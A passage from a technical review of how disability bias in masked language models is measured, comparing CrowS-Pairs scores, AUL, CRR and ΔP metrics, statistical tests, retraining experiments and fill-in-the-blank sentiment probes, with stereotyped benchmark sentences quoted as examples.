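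McNemar's test takes account of this by using only the pairs on which the metrics disagree. If neither metric tended to give higher scores, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, again like a coin toss. The same difference of eight pairs can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many disagreements produced it:

| Stereotyped only under A | Stereotyped only under B | Exact p | Mid-p |
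|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.215 | 0.163 |

The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. It tends to be too conservative when there are few disagreements. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013), this version was a compromise between exact tests, which were too conservative, and approximate tests, which often produced too many false positives. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for small evaluations of language models.

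The test requires the result for each pair, because the two totals don't show how often the metrics disagreed. A significant result means that one metric tends to give higher scores than the other on pairs like these, but it doesn't show which metric is more accurate.

McNemar's test can also compare two models under one metric. ALBERT made 12 more stereotyped choices than BERT. Even if the models disagreed on as many pairs as their totals allow, 23 in one direction and 11 in the other, the mid-p value would be 0.041, so the difference is significant by this test however their choices were distributed across the pairs.

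### Nine categories at once

Testing all nine categories increases the risk of a false positive. If a model had no preference in any category and the tests were independent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Someone who reported only the significant result could easily be reporting noise.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so each category is tested at 0.56%. For disability, this raises the requirement from 39 pairs to 42, or a score of 70.0. RoBERTa and ALBERT still pass. But the correction also makes a real disability bias even easier to miss, because the chance of detecting a true rate of 60% falls from 26% to about 7%.

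Researchers who decide in advance to study only disability don't need to correct for the eight other categories. They do need a correction if they try several metrics or models and highlight the most striking result. Arawjo recommends less severe corrections than Bonferroni for comparisons that use the same items, because their results tend to be correlated.

### What to report with a disability score

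*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that their creators rarely ran statistical tests. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 16% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology now asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov.

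A disability score should come with the number of pairs and the number of stereotyped choices, so that anyone can recalculate the interval and the test. The report should also name the exact model, the version of the sentences and the metric, and say how many training runs the score covers. If it compares metrics or models, it should include the size of the difference, an interval for that difference and a paired test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, gives an example of a comparison reported on one line, with a difference of 3.1 points, its interval, a paired p-value and the number of items. Publishing the result for every pair lets other researchers make further comparisons and check whether the outcome depends on a few faulty pairs.

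For a score that isn't significant, the report should also state how large a bias the test could have missed. The entry for BERT might read, "BERT base, in one training run, scored 61.7 (37 of 60 disability pairs) with the original CrowS-Pairs sentences and metric. The 95% Wilson interval is 49.0 to 72.9, and the exact two-sided p-value against 50 is 0.092. If the true rate were 60%, a test of this size would detect the bias about a quarter of the time."

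## Comparing metrics on the same disability pairs

With only 60 disability pairs, any single score is imprecise, but two metrics can still be compared fairly well when they score the same model on the same pairs. Zalkikar and Chandra compared seven metrics on four models, and their results are the most direct evidence that common metrics understate disability bias. They published the scores for each category, so readers can check how large the gaps between metrics are, whether they are specific to disability, and whether there are good reasons to trust the higher scores.

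### Four metrics based on the model's top guess

The metrics that Zalkikar and Chandra favour hide one word at a time, as the pseudo-log-likelihood does. They then measure how far the true word falls behind the word that the model considers most probable. One of them, Complementary Reciprocal Rank (CRR), comes from Flavia Salutari and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023 while studying how masked language models handle African American English. CRR uses only the rank of the true word, r(w), where the model's top guess has rank 1:

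CRR(w) = 1 − 1/r(w)

Salutari and colleagues also proposed ΔP, the probability of the top guess minus the probability of the true word. Zalkikar and Chandra replaced both probabilities with their logarithms, so that differences between improbable words count for more:

ΔP(w) = log P(top guess) − log P(w)

They then added two versions weighted by attention. As in AULA, α(w) is the average attention on the word:

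CRRA(w) = α(w) × (1 + log r(w))

ΔPA(w) = α(w) × ΔP(w)

A sentence's score is the average over all its tokens, including the group term. A lower score means a better prediction, so the bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence has the lower score.

This worked example uses the earlier sentence in which distilRoBERTa had to fill in "money". The ranks in this table are real, but the probabilities and the attention weight of 0.08 in both sentences are invented.

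| | "The poor" | "The rich" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top guess | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "money" | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Rank of "money" | 5 | 4 |
| CRR | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ΔP | 1.61 | 2.08 |
| CRRA | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ΔPA | 0.13 | 0.17 |

For the word "money", CRR and CRRA favour the sentence about the rich, while ΔP and ΔPA favour the sentence about the poor. "Money" is slightly more probable in the sentence about the rich, but its probability is further below that of the top guess there, "wealth", which has a very high probability.

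ΔP is closely related to the older likelihood metrics. The sum of ΔP over a sentence is the total log probability of the model's top guesses minus the sentence's pseudo-log-likelihood. Unlike the CrowS-Pairs score, ΔP adjusts for how confident the model is at each blank, includes the group term, and divides by the number of tokens.

CRR is a bigger departure, and it changes much more near the top of the ranking than further down. If an ordinary word moves from rank 1 to rank 2, its CRR rises from 0 to 0.5. If a stereotyped word moves from rank 1,000 to rank 50, its CRR only falls from 0.999 to 0.980. Easy words like "people" can therefore outweigh the stereotyped word even more than they do in the CrowS-Pairs score. Zalkikar and Chandra defend ranks by arguing that probabilities can be nearly uniform in some models, and that likelihoods are too sensitive when several words would fit a blank.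 These concerns are reasonable, but they don't imply that CRR is better at detecting stereotypes.

CRRA differs from CRR multiplied by attention because it uses the logarithm of the rank and doesn't fall to zero when the model ranks the correct word first. If every word in a sentence ranks first, the sentence's CRRA is the average attention on its words, so a comparison between two such sentences would depend only on attention.

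### The disability scores

Zalkikar and Chandra tested the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, along with DistilBERT and distilRoBERTa. Their BERT is the uncased version, which ignores capital letters. These are the disability scores on the original 60 pairs:

| Metric | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | distilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs score | 61.7 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| AUL | 38.3 | 43.3 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
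| AULA | 41.7 | 51.7 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
| CRR | 80.0 | 75.0 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| CRRA | 71.7 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| ΔP | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
| ΔPA | 75.0 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

For BERT, each of the four newer metrics gives a higher score than any of the three older ones, and the highest and lowest scores differ by 25 of the 60 pairs. DistilBERT shows much the same pattern, but this isn't independent confirmation, because DistilBERT is a compressed model trained partly to reproduce BERT's predictions.

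The metrics nearly agree on RoBERTa, where the highest and lowest scores are only three pairs apart. For distilRoBERTa, the CrowS-Pairs score is higher than CRR, ΔP and ΔPA, and only CRRA is higher. The CrowS-Pairs formula therefore doesn't seem to miss disability stereotypes in every model. The gap between metrics seems to depend on the combination of model, formula and sentences.

The older metrics also give conflicting results. On BERT, 37 pairs count as stereotyped under the CrowS-Pairs score and 23 under AUL, which are equally far from an even split in opposite directions. Neither difference is significant (p = 0.092 for both). The claim that "other metrics" underestimate BERT's disability bias therefore combines two different results, a moderate preference for stereotypes under the CrowS-Pairs score and a moderate preference against them under AUL.

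The choice of metric could affect which bias a developer decides to work on. Among the nine bias categories, BERT's score for disability is the highest by CRR and ΔP, the fifth highest by the CrowS-Pairs score, and the second lowest by AUL.

### Whether the gaps could be chance

McNemar's test needs the number of pairs on which two metrics disagree, and the published tables only give totals. The totals do limit the possibilities, however. On BERT, CRR counts 48 pairs as stereotyped and the CrowS-Pairs score counts 37. At one extreme, CRR counts the same 37 pairs and 11 others. At the other, 12 pairs are stereotyped only under the CrowS-Pairs score and 23 only under CRR. This table gives the mid-p value at both extremes for three comparisons on BERT:

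| Comparison | Stereotyped pairs | Mid-p with fewest disagreements | Mid-p with most disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRR and AUL | 48 and 23 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| CRR and CrowS-Pairs score | 48 and 37 | below 0.001 | 0.065 |
| ΔP and CrowS-Pairs score | 46 and 37 | 0.002 | 0.14 |

The difference between CRR and AUL is clear whatever the results for individual pairs were. It remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 48 possible comparisons between a newer and an older metric across the four models.

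The difference between CRR and the CrowS-Pairs score is significant if they disagree on 29 pairs or fewer. If their choices were unrelated, we would expect about 26 disagreements. Because both metrics score hidden words in the same sentences, they probably disagree less often than that, so the difference is probably significant as a single comparison. After correcting for 48 comparisons, it would be significant only if the metrics disagreed on just 11 pairs, all in the same direction. The evidence is weaker for ΔP and for DistilBERT, where CRR is only eight pairs above the CrowS-Pairs score.

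For RoBERTa, CRR is three pairs above the CrowS-Pairs score. Three disagreements in the same direction give an exact p-value of 0.25, so this difference can't be significant. The same applies to distilRoBERTa, where the CrowS-Pairs score is three pairs above ΔP.

Like the intervals for single scores, these tests assume independent pairs, so the true p-values may be somewhat higher.

### Other categories and other versions of BERT

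A low AUL score for disability would be more informative if AUL gave normal scores for everything else. It doesn't, as BERT's scores for all nine categories show:

| Category | CrowS-Pairs score | AUL | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 71.4 | 66.7 | 59.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 | 50.0 | 72.6 |
| Physical appearance | 63.5 | 30.2 | 71.4 |
| Nationality | 62.9 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Disability | 61.7 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
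| Socioeconomic status | 59.9 | 43.0 | 59.3 |
| Race | 58.1 | 48.8 | 63.0 |
| Gender | 58.0 | 46.6 | 54.2 |
| Age | 55.2 | 51.7 | 59.8 |

AUL is below the CrowS-Pairs score in every category and below 50 in five of them. It is even lower for physical appearance than for disability, and the gap between AUL and CRR is about the same for both (41 and 42 points, respectively). Whatever lowers AUL on this version of BERT affects many kinds of stereotype.

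The gap between CRR and the CrowS-Pairs score looks more specific to disability. For BERT, CRR is 18 points higher for disability but no more than 8 points higher in any other category, and it is lower in four, including religion, where it is 12 points lower. These differences largely cancel out, so the overall scores are almost the same, 61.1 and 60.5. DistilBERT has a similar pattern, with CRR 13 points higher for disability and 16 points lower for religion. A small category is more likely to show a large gap by chance, but disability stands out in both models, which is some evidence that the formulas score disability sentences differently.

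AUL doesn't always give low disability scores. Kaneko and Bollegala tested the cased version of BERT, which distinguishes capital letters, on the same 60 pairs and got 73.3 for AUL, 75.0 for AULA and 68.3 for the CrowS-Pairs score. Disability scored highest of all the categories under both AUL and AULA. The two versions of BERT have the same architecture and very similar training, but their AUL scores for disability are 35 points apart, so anyone claiming that AUL understates disability bias in BERT has to specify the version. This instability also matters for Liu's later bell-curve measure, which is built on AUL scores.

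The CrowS-Pairs score can also show a strong preference for disability stereotypes. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* used it to test RobBERT, a Dutch model based on RoBERTa, on 58 translated disability pairs. RobBERT chose the stereotyped sentence in 47 of them, and its score of 81.0 was the highest for any of the seven models in any category. On a revised English set, BERT scored 62.1 and RoBERTa-large 67.2, while both French models scored 62.7 on the French sentences. The translations differ from the original pairs, so these scores can't show what RobBERT's CRR would be, but they make it less likely that the formula keeps disability scores low.

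### Agreement with human raters

Zalkikar and Chandra give two reasons for trusting their metrics, and the first is agreement with people. To decide which pairs people considered biased, they applied much the same rule that Nangia and colleagues used to check the crowdworkers' pairs. This gave 1,450 biased pairs and 58 unbiased ones. They then checked how well each metric separated the two groups.

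They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the metric gives a higher value to a randomly chosen biased pair than to a randomly chosen unbiased pair. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For BERT and RoBERTa, at least one of the four newer metrics had a larger area than AUL and AULA.

This comparison left out the CrowS-Pairs score, so even a decisive result would not show whether CRR's score of 80.0 for BERT is more accurate than the CrowS-Pairs score of 61.7.

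The comparison also provides almost no evidence about disability, because only about two of the 58 unbiased pairs would concern disability if they were spread evenly across the dataset. Even for the whole dataset, 58 is a small number. A metric that guessed at random would have a standard error of about 0.04 in its area under the curve, so small differences between metrics could easily be noise. Testing four newer metrics also makes it more likely that at least one beats the older ones by chance. All the pairs had already passed a similar check, so the 58 that failed here are probably borderline cases.

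A more basic problem is that the raters judged whether a pair expresses a stereotype, while a metric measures whether a model has learned it. A perfect metric applied to a model that had learned no stereotypes would show no difference between the two groups of pairs, and so would fail this test. The test works only if the model has learned the same associations as the raters, and whether it has is part of what researchers want to find out. Zalkikar and Chandra partly acknowledge this by making their result conditional on the models being biased against disadvantaged groups.

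Kaneko and Bollegala had used a similar test to support their own metrics. With a different cut-off of more than three "biased" ratings out of six, they found that AUL and AULA agreed with the raters better than the CrowS-Pairs score did. So both pairs of researchers found that the metrics they had proposed agreed better with human ratings. The results are compatible because the metrics and models differed, but they make the ratings a weak basis for choosing a metric.

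### Adding a known bias by retraining

The retraining test is better evidence because the direction of the added bias is known. For each of the four models, Zalkikar and Chandra trained one copy on the stereotyped CrowS-Pairs sentences and another on the less stereotyped ones. They trained on 80% of the sentences for 30 passes, with 15% of the tokens hidden, and used the other 20% to monitor progress.

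They then calculated how strongly each retrained model and its original preferred the stereotyped sentence in each pair. The retraining score is the percentage of pairs in which this preference was stronger after retraining. It should be above 50 for a model retrained on stereotyped sentences and below 50 for one retrained on the others. They checked this in 72 cases for each metric, covering four models, nine categories and two kinds of retraining.

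CRR, ΔP and ΔPA were correct in every case, and CRRA was correct in 99%. The older metrics did slightly worse, at 94% for the CrowS-Pairs score, 93% for AUL and 88% for AULA. CRRA's only error was on disability, after the researchers had trained DistilBERT on stereotyped sentences.

The disability results give a more mixed picture than the overall percentages. The last two columns in this table are averages across the four models, calculated from the published scores:

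| Metric | Correct, all categories | Correct, disability | Disability, after stereotyped training | Disability, after less stereotyped training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs score | 94% | 7 of 8 | 53 | 21 |
| AUL | 93% | 7 of 8 | 76 | 40 |
| AULA | 88% | 7 of 8 | 71 | 38 |
| CRR | 100% | 8 of 8 | 66 | 17 |
| CRRA | 99% | 7 of 8 | 59 | 9 |
| ΔP | 100% | 8 of 8 | 81 | 6 |
| ΔPA | 100% | 8 of 8 | 79 | 9 |

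On disability, four of the seven metrics each made exactly one mistake out of eight, and in each case the score was on the wrong side of 50 by only one or two pairs. For example, the CrowS-Pairs score for distilRoBERTa and the CRRA score for DistilBERT were both 46.7 when they should have been above 50. The difference between seven and eight correct results out of eight is too small to rank the metrics.

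The size of the response is more informative. The CrowS-Pairs score for disability barely registered the bias added by training on stereotyped sentences. After that training, it was 58.3 for RoBERTa, 56.7 for BERT, 51.7 for DistilBERT and 46.7 for distilRoBERTa. This is probably the best evidence that the score can miss disability stereotypes that a model has learned. But the score clearly registered the effect of training on the less stereotyped sentences, after which it ranged from 20.0 to 23.3. Zalkikar and Chandra don't explain this asymmetry.

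AUL was sensitive to added stereotypes, even though it gave BERT the lowest disability score before retraining. Its sensitivity was higher than CRR's for DistilBERT (80.0 against 58.3) and distilRoBERTa (80.0 against 56.7), equal for RoBERTa (78.3), and lower only for BERT (65.0 against 71.7). By this standard, AUL was a better metric for disability than CRR in this experiment. AUL was less sensitive to the opposite change, with an average of 40. ΔP was the most sensitive metric on average in both directions.

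### Training on the test

Zalkikar and Chandra retrained the models on about four fifths of the sentences they scored. After 30 passes, a model can memorize a sentence without learning anything general about the group it describes. In one example, the stereotyped sentence says that a Black man had a bad temper, and the other says the same about a white man. After DistilBERT was trained on stereotyped sentences, its CRR for the first sentence fell from 0.388 to less than 0.001, which means it had learned to guess practically every word. Its CRR for the other sentence, which differs by one word, also fell, from 0.314 to 0.093.

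Metrics that score the group term have an advantage in this comparison. A model trained on "People with autism will always be child-like" learns to predict "child-like" after "will always be", and it can do so whether the sentence says "with autism" or "without autism". The training shows most clearly in the blank before "autism", where the model now gives "with" a higher probability. CRR, ΔP and AUL all score that word, but the CrowS-Pairs score leaves it out. This could explain why the CrowS-Pairs score responded so weakly to the added stereotypes, but not why it responded strongly to the opposite training.

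Memorization could also have affected CRRA. Once a model ranks nearly every word in both sentences first, small differences in attention can decide which sentence has the lower CRRA. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have checked whether it caused the mistake on disability.

The retraining also matched the newer metrics, CRR and ΔP, because it trained the models to fill in blanks and these metrics measure how well a model does that. AUL gives the model complete sentences, so AUL detects the change indirectly. Zalkikar and Chandra consider this match appropriate, but Kaneko and Bollegala point out that many applications give the model complete sentences rather than blanks to fill in. The retraining test can't show which metric is better, because that depends on how people will use the model.

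A harder version of the test would train the models on new text that expresses the same stereotypes in different words, such as stories in which autistic adults behave like children. If a metric then gave higher scores on the original pairs, it would be detecting a learned association, because the training text would not contain those sentences. Varying the amount of new text would also show whether scores rise as more bias is added. Zalkikar and Chandra call for research on how changes in a model's bias relate to the bias in the retraining text.

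### What the group term could add

The newer metrics may also give higher scores before any retraining because they include the group term, which the CrowS-Pairs score leaves out. The inflated probabilities of multi-token terms, described earlier, could favour the sentence about disabled people. This is an inference from the formulas and needs testing.

Suppose a sentence has eight shared tokens, and the model predicts them equally well whether the sentence is about "white" or "mentally ill" people. Their CRR values total 4.8 in both versions. If "white" ranks fiftieth among the predictions for its blank, it adds 0.98, and the average over nine tokens is 0.64. In the other version, seeing "ill" helps the model guess "mentally", which ranks third and adds 0.67. Seeing "mentally" makes "ill" the top guess, which adds 0, so the average over ten tokens is 0.55.

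CRR would count this pair as a clear preference for the stereotype, although the shared words show no such preference. ΔP would usually do the same, because both parts of the phrase are close to the model's top guess. The CrowS-Pairs score would be tied.

For BERT, CRR counts a net 11 more pairs as stereotyped than the CrowS-Pairs score does. This effect could explain much of the difference if most of the seven known pairs that contrast "mentally ill" with "white" are labeled as disability pairs and CRR reverses their results. We can't tell whether it does without the results for individual pairs.

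RoBERTa's results don't fit this explanation well. "Mentally ill" is also at least two tokens for RoBERTa, which tends to split more words than BERT does. RoBERTa's CRR should therefore be inflated too, but it is only three pairs above the CrowS-Pairs score. RoBERTa may predict the shared words in a way that hides the effect, or the effect may be small and something else may raise CRR for BERT. The higher frequency of words such as "normal" and "healthy" also tends to lower CRR.

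Zalkikar and Chandra have released a software package for calculating their metrics, so anyone could easily test this by computing CRR and ΔP over only the shared words. If BERT's CRR fell from 80.0 to near 61.7, the group term would explain the gap. If it stayed near 80, the CrowS-Pairs score would look much more like an underestimate.

### Larger tests and newer models

No one seems to have published a reply re-examining Zalkikar and Chandra's disability results. The largest related test, *Social Bias Probing* (Marchiori Manerba and colleagues), combines 55 terms for disabled people, some of them slurs, with 572 stereotypes to produce 31,460 test sentences about disability, compared with 120 in CrowS-Pairs. The stereotypes came from annotators' descriptions of what offensive social media posts imply, so they cover contempt better than pity.

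They tested two sizes each of five kinds of model, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, but not BERT or RoBERTa. Their score measures how much a model's predictions vary with the group named. Disability had the highest score of the four categories in one model, the second highest in two and the third highest in seven. Religion usually scored highest and nationality lowest. Disability doesn't stand out on this measure as it does under CRR, but the other categories also differ, because race is included under nationality and sexual orientation under gender.

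Marchiori Manerba and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare how benchmarks rank the ten models by overall bias. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet were very similar, with a tau of 0.911, but the ranking from the new test was unrelated to either (−0.022). They conclude that models encode a broader range of biases than earlier benchmarks had shown. The disagreement only partly supports this conclusion, because their test changed both the sentences and the formula.

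Combining every stereotype with every term causes problems for disability because some claims are true of one group and false of another. Deaf people can't hear but most wheelchair users can, so a model that has learned this will show variation without being prejudiced. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues acknowledge that a statement's connotations can change with the group it describes. They also removed stereotypes that the tested models found very improbable, which helps exclude garbled sentences but could also exclude beliefs the models hadn't learned. The test doesn't compare formulas on the same sentences, so it can't show whether CRR or the CrowS-Pairs score is more accurate.

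There seem to be no published disability scores for newer encoders such as ModernBERT, a redesigned successor to BERT from 2024. Recent work on encoders still often leaves disability out. For example, *RobustDebias* (2026) tests a method for reducing bias during fine-tuning and measures bias by gender, race and religion. It uses CrowS-Pairs, despite the benchmark's known faults, because researchers still use it widely, but it doesn't evaluate the disability pairs.

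## Cross-checking with the words a model puts in the blank

Every metric compared so far scores sentences that people wrote in advance. A fill-in-the-blank probe instead gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "A deaf person is ___", and records the words it ranks highest. Researchers still choose the group and the wording, but the model supplies the association, so the test isn't limited to stereotypes that a crowdworker thought of. A probe also avoids part of the synonym problem, because it records whichever word the model gives the highest probability.

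Most probes rate the model's words with a sentiment classifier, a program that scores text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Sentence pairs don't need this step because the writer has already marked one sentence as more stereotyped. The probes therefore measure whether a model uses more negative words after a mention of disability. Negative sentiment overlaps with stereotyping but isn't the same thing, because pity can sound positive and a plain fact can sound negative.

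### Negative words after disability phrases

Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, collected 56 English phrases for disabled people. Following guidelines from three US organizations, they classed phrases such as "a blind person" as recommended and phrases such as "a sight-deficient person" as non-recommended. They probed BERT with the 22 recommended phrases and, for comparison, "a person without a disability". They put each phrase before "is ___" and made further versions about family and friends, such as "my sibling" and "my partner". For each of the seven versions, they kept BERT's ten highest-ranked words for the blank.

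To judge the words, they ran Google's sentiment classifier on sentences like "A person is punished", without the disability phrase. A low rating therefore comes from BERT's word and not from the classifier's reaction to a word like "deaf". This table gives the share of BERT's words that got a negative rating:

| Phrases about | Negative words |
|---|---|
| Mobility | 35% |
| Cerebral palsy | 34% |
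| Short stature | 34% |
| Sight | 29% |
| Hearing | 28% |
| Other physical disabilities | 23% |
| Disability in general | 20% |
| Chronic illness | 19% |
| Mental health | 19% |
| **No disability** | **18%** |
| Epilepsy | 16% |
| Dyslexia and ADHD | 14% |
| Down's syndrome | 9% |

Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that BERT associates disability with more negative words. Nine of the 12 disability categories fit that conclusion, some barely, but Down's syndrome drew half as many negative words as having no disability. The comparison also relies on a single phrase and about 70 words. Even if each word is treated as an independent observation, only mobility, short stature and cerebral palsy differ significantly from the comparison phrase.

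"A person without a disability" is a poor baseline because it contains the word "disability", and people probably write it mostly when discussing disability law or benefits. If BERT fills the blank with negative words for those reasons, the probe understates the difference.

The most common negative word was "punished", which BERT suggested for 29% of the sentences, followed by "forbidden" at 9% and "cursed" and "banned" at slightly lower rates. Most of these words describe how other people treat someone rather than what the person is like. They may come from text that reports or even condemns the mistreatment of disabled people. A crowdworker asked for a stereotype probably wouldn't write "Deaf people are punished", so the probe found something that pair tests leave out, but it isn't clear that it is a stereotype.

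Counting the top ten words also ignores how probable they are. If "punished" has a probability of 20% after one phrase and 0.5% after another, it counts as one word in ten both times. The count can hide a large difference between two groups or exaggerate a tiny one.

### Toxicity ratings and online comments

Hutchinson and colleagues also tested Perspective, a classifier that websites use to find abusive comments, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1. "I am a tall person" got 0.03, "I am a deaf person" got 0.44, and "I am a person with mental illness" got 0.62. The effect was much smaller in ordinary writing. When they took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with each disability phrase, the average toxicity rating rose by 0.057 for non-recommended phrases but only 0.007 for recommended ones.

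The sentiment classifier's ratings of the same sentences fell by an average of 0.04 with recommended phrases and 0.06 with non-recommended ones. "A person without a disability" lowered them by 0.05, so part of the drop must come from something other than references to disabled people, such as the word "disability" itself.

To look for a source of these associations, Hutchinson and colleagues examined a public collection of online comments, 405,000 of which were labelled for mentions of disability. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% in the whole collection. They balanced the toxic and non-toxic comments, then scored words on whether they were unusually common alongside mentions of mental illness. Scores above 1.96 were statistically significant. "Treatment" scored 9.6, as one would expect, but "homeless" scored 12.2, "guns" 8.4 and "drugs"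 6.2.

This shows how text can link mental illness with violence and poverty even when nobody states a stereotype. It doesn't explain BERT's results, though, because BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, not on these comments. BERT's share of negative words for mental health was also only one percentage point above the baseline.

### Adding race, gender and more verbs

In *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination*, Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm (2021) extended the probe to people with several identities. They gave the large version of BERT sentences such as "The Black deaf person leads ___", with 14 verbs ranging from "has" and "feels" to "supervises" and "innovates". Combining disability phrases with six terms for race and 17 for gender identity or sexual orientation produced 21,182 sentences. They put BERT's words into neutral sentences about "the person" and rated them with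 Google's classifier:

| Sentences mention | Number of sentences | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 14 | −0.013 |
| Disability | 168 | −0.088 |
| Disability and race | 1,008 | −0.080 |
| Disability and gender | 2,856 | −0.088 |
| Disability, race and gender | 17,136 | −0.030 |

Mentioning disability lowered the average significantly, and adding either race or gender made no significant difference. When sentences mentioned all three, the average was close to neutral and did not differ significantly from that of the control sentences. Phrases that combine three identities are very rare in text, so BERT may have learned little about them. Hassan and colleagues didn't test race or gender without disability, so their results can't separate the effect of the combination from the effects of its parts.

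The control group is the weakest part of the design because it has only one sentence per verb. Its average was near zero partly because negative words after "has" offset positive ones after "develops". The researchers also discarded 61% of BERT's words, mostly punctuation and ungrammatical endings, after inspecting them by hand. One of the 12 phrases they counted as a disability was "person without a disability", which probably made the difference a little smaller.

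Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022) used a stronger control in *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*. They hid the subject in sentences such as "___ has depression" and added up the probabilities that RoBERTa gave to words for women (32%) and for men (19%). The gap was 13 points for mental illnesses but only 4 for physical conditions such as diabetes, so most of it is specific to mental illness. The gap may partly reflect real diagnoses, which are more common in women, though Lin and colleagues point out that men are underdiagnosed. CrowS-Pairs can't reveal this kind of association, because each of its disability pairs changes whether a person is disabled, not who the disabled person is.

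### Deleting the disability term before scoring

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2022), in *A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities*, compared BERT with GPT-2 and with 11 sets of word embeddings. They tested the two language models on sentences that differed only in the term before "man", "woman" or "person", using 21 disability terms, three terms for nondisabled people, and 100 verbs. BERT filled the blank in "a man has ___" with "changed" and the blank in "a deafblind man has ___" with "died".

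They then deleted the disability term and rated the remaining text with VADER, a sentiment tool based on a dictionary of rated words. The average rating was 0.06 lower with a disability term than without one for both BERT and GPT-2, while terms for nondisabled people raised it by 0.01. All these differences were statistically significant. They are small on a scale from −1 to +1, but an average can hide rare, extreme completions. For example, if one sentence in ten scored −0.6 because the model filled in a word like "died", and the rest scored 0, the average would be −0.06.

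Venkit and colleagues tested word embeddings, which have no blanks to fill, by doing arithmetic on the lists of numbers that represent words. In one set, adding "disabled" to "good" and subtracting "non-disabled" gave a result close to "bad", while the reverse gave "great". When they put the resulting adjectives into sentences, the shift towards disability lowered ratings in all 11 sets. But the shift towards nondisabled people also lowered ratings in ten of the 11, and the average gap between the two was only about 0.02. They suggest that words like "non-disabled" mostly appear in writing about disability and pick up the same associations. Naming the unmarked group is a problem here, as it is in sentence pairs.

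Some of the sentences given to BERT and GPT-2 are also ungrammatical. Thirteen of the 21 disability terms are nouns, such as "epilepsy" and "blindness", and the template turns them into phrases like "The epilepsy person has ___". The three terms for nondisabled people are all adjectives, which fit the template. Bad grammar could therefore explain some of the difference between the groups, but nobody seems to have checked how much.

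### Warmth, competence and stigma

Two other studies put words from a fixed list in the blank. This gives up some of the openness of a probe, but it lets researchers test particular attitudes without a sentiment classifier. Herold and colleagues used 1,256 adjectives, which earlier research had linked to high or low warmth or competence. They hid the word for the group and calculated how much seeing the trait changed its probability:

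association = log [P(group word | trait visible) / P(group word | trait hidden)]

Dividing by the second probability removes the effect of how common the group word is. Suppose that including "friendly" in the sentence lowers the probability of "deaf" from 0.0010 to 0.0005 and that of "hearing" from 0.0004 to 0.0003. The associations are −0.69 and −0.29, so BERT associates friendliness more with hearing people than with deaf people, by 0.40, even though it still gives "deaf" the higher probability.

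The earlier finding that BERT associates disabled people less with warm and competent traits comes from this calculation, which also linked "hearing" more strongly than "deaf" to immoral, unsociable and dependent traits. This is more likely to be because BERT has learned little about "deaf" as a description of a person than because it stereotypes hearing people both favourably and unfavourably on every dimension. The evidence of prejudice is that the gap was larger for positive traits than for negative ones.

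That evidence depends on which word is hidden. When Herold and colleagues hid the trait and left the group word visible, as an ordinary probe does, BERT favoured the nondisabled group for every kind of trait, and the differences between warmth and competence disappeared.

Mina and colleagues hid the name of an illness in statements from a stigma questionnaire. Overall, an English model and a Spanish model both gave higher scores to mental than to physical illnesses, but they differed on individual attitudes. The English model, trained on mental health forums on Reddit, scored mental illnesses higher for every attitude except avoidance. The Spanish model, trained on medical text, scored mental illnesses higher for avoidance, blame, coercion and segregation, but physical illnesses higher for anger, dangerousness, help and pity. Its result for dangerousness contradicts the common stereotype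 that people with mental illnesses are dangerous.

This split makes the Spanish results more informative. If the names of mental illnesses scored higher just because they were common in the training text, they should have scored higher for every attitude. The English results are close to that pattern. Mina and colleagues take the consistent results across questions about each attitude as a sign that the models have learned a particular view, but a common illness name would score well in every question, which could by itself explain the consistency. A neutral statement such as "I know someone who has ___" would have provided a baseline.

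They went further than the other studies in tracing associations to the training text. They used another language model to place each sentence that mentioned an illness on the two dimensions of the Stereotype Content Model, warmth and competence. In the Reddit posts, the few mentions of physical illness clustered at very high warmth, while mentions of mental illness ranged from cold and competent to warm and incompetent. In the Spanish medical text, mentions of physical illness were also warmer on the whole.

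This is a plausible source for the English model's preferences, but the method couldn't separate attitudes to an illness from attitudes to people who have it. For example, one Spanish sentence describes a 74-year-old woman who was very anxious after an animal bite, but it expresses no view of anxious people. For the Spanish model, Mina and colleagues also link the cold mentions of physical illness to anger, and the warm ones to help and pity. This explanation is so flexible that it could fit almost any result.

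Masked models also can't answer the questionnaire on its original rating scale, so their results have no human benchmark. Chat models can answer such questions, and *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, a 2025 study, compared their answers with those of 1,171 people in a US survey. GPT-4o showed less stigma than the respondents towards depression and about as much towards schizophrenia.

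### Where sentiment goes wrong

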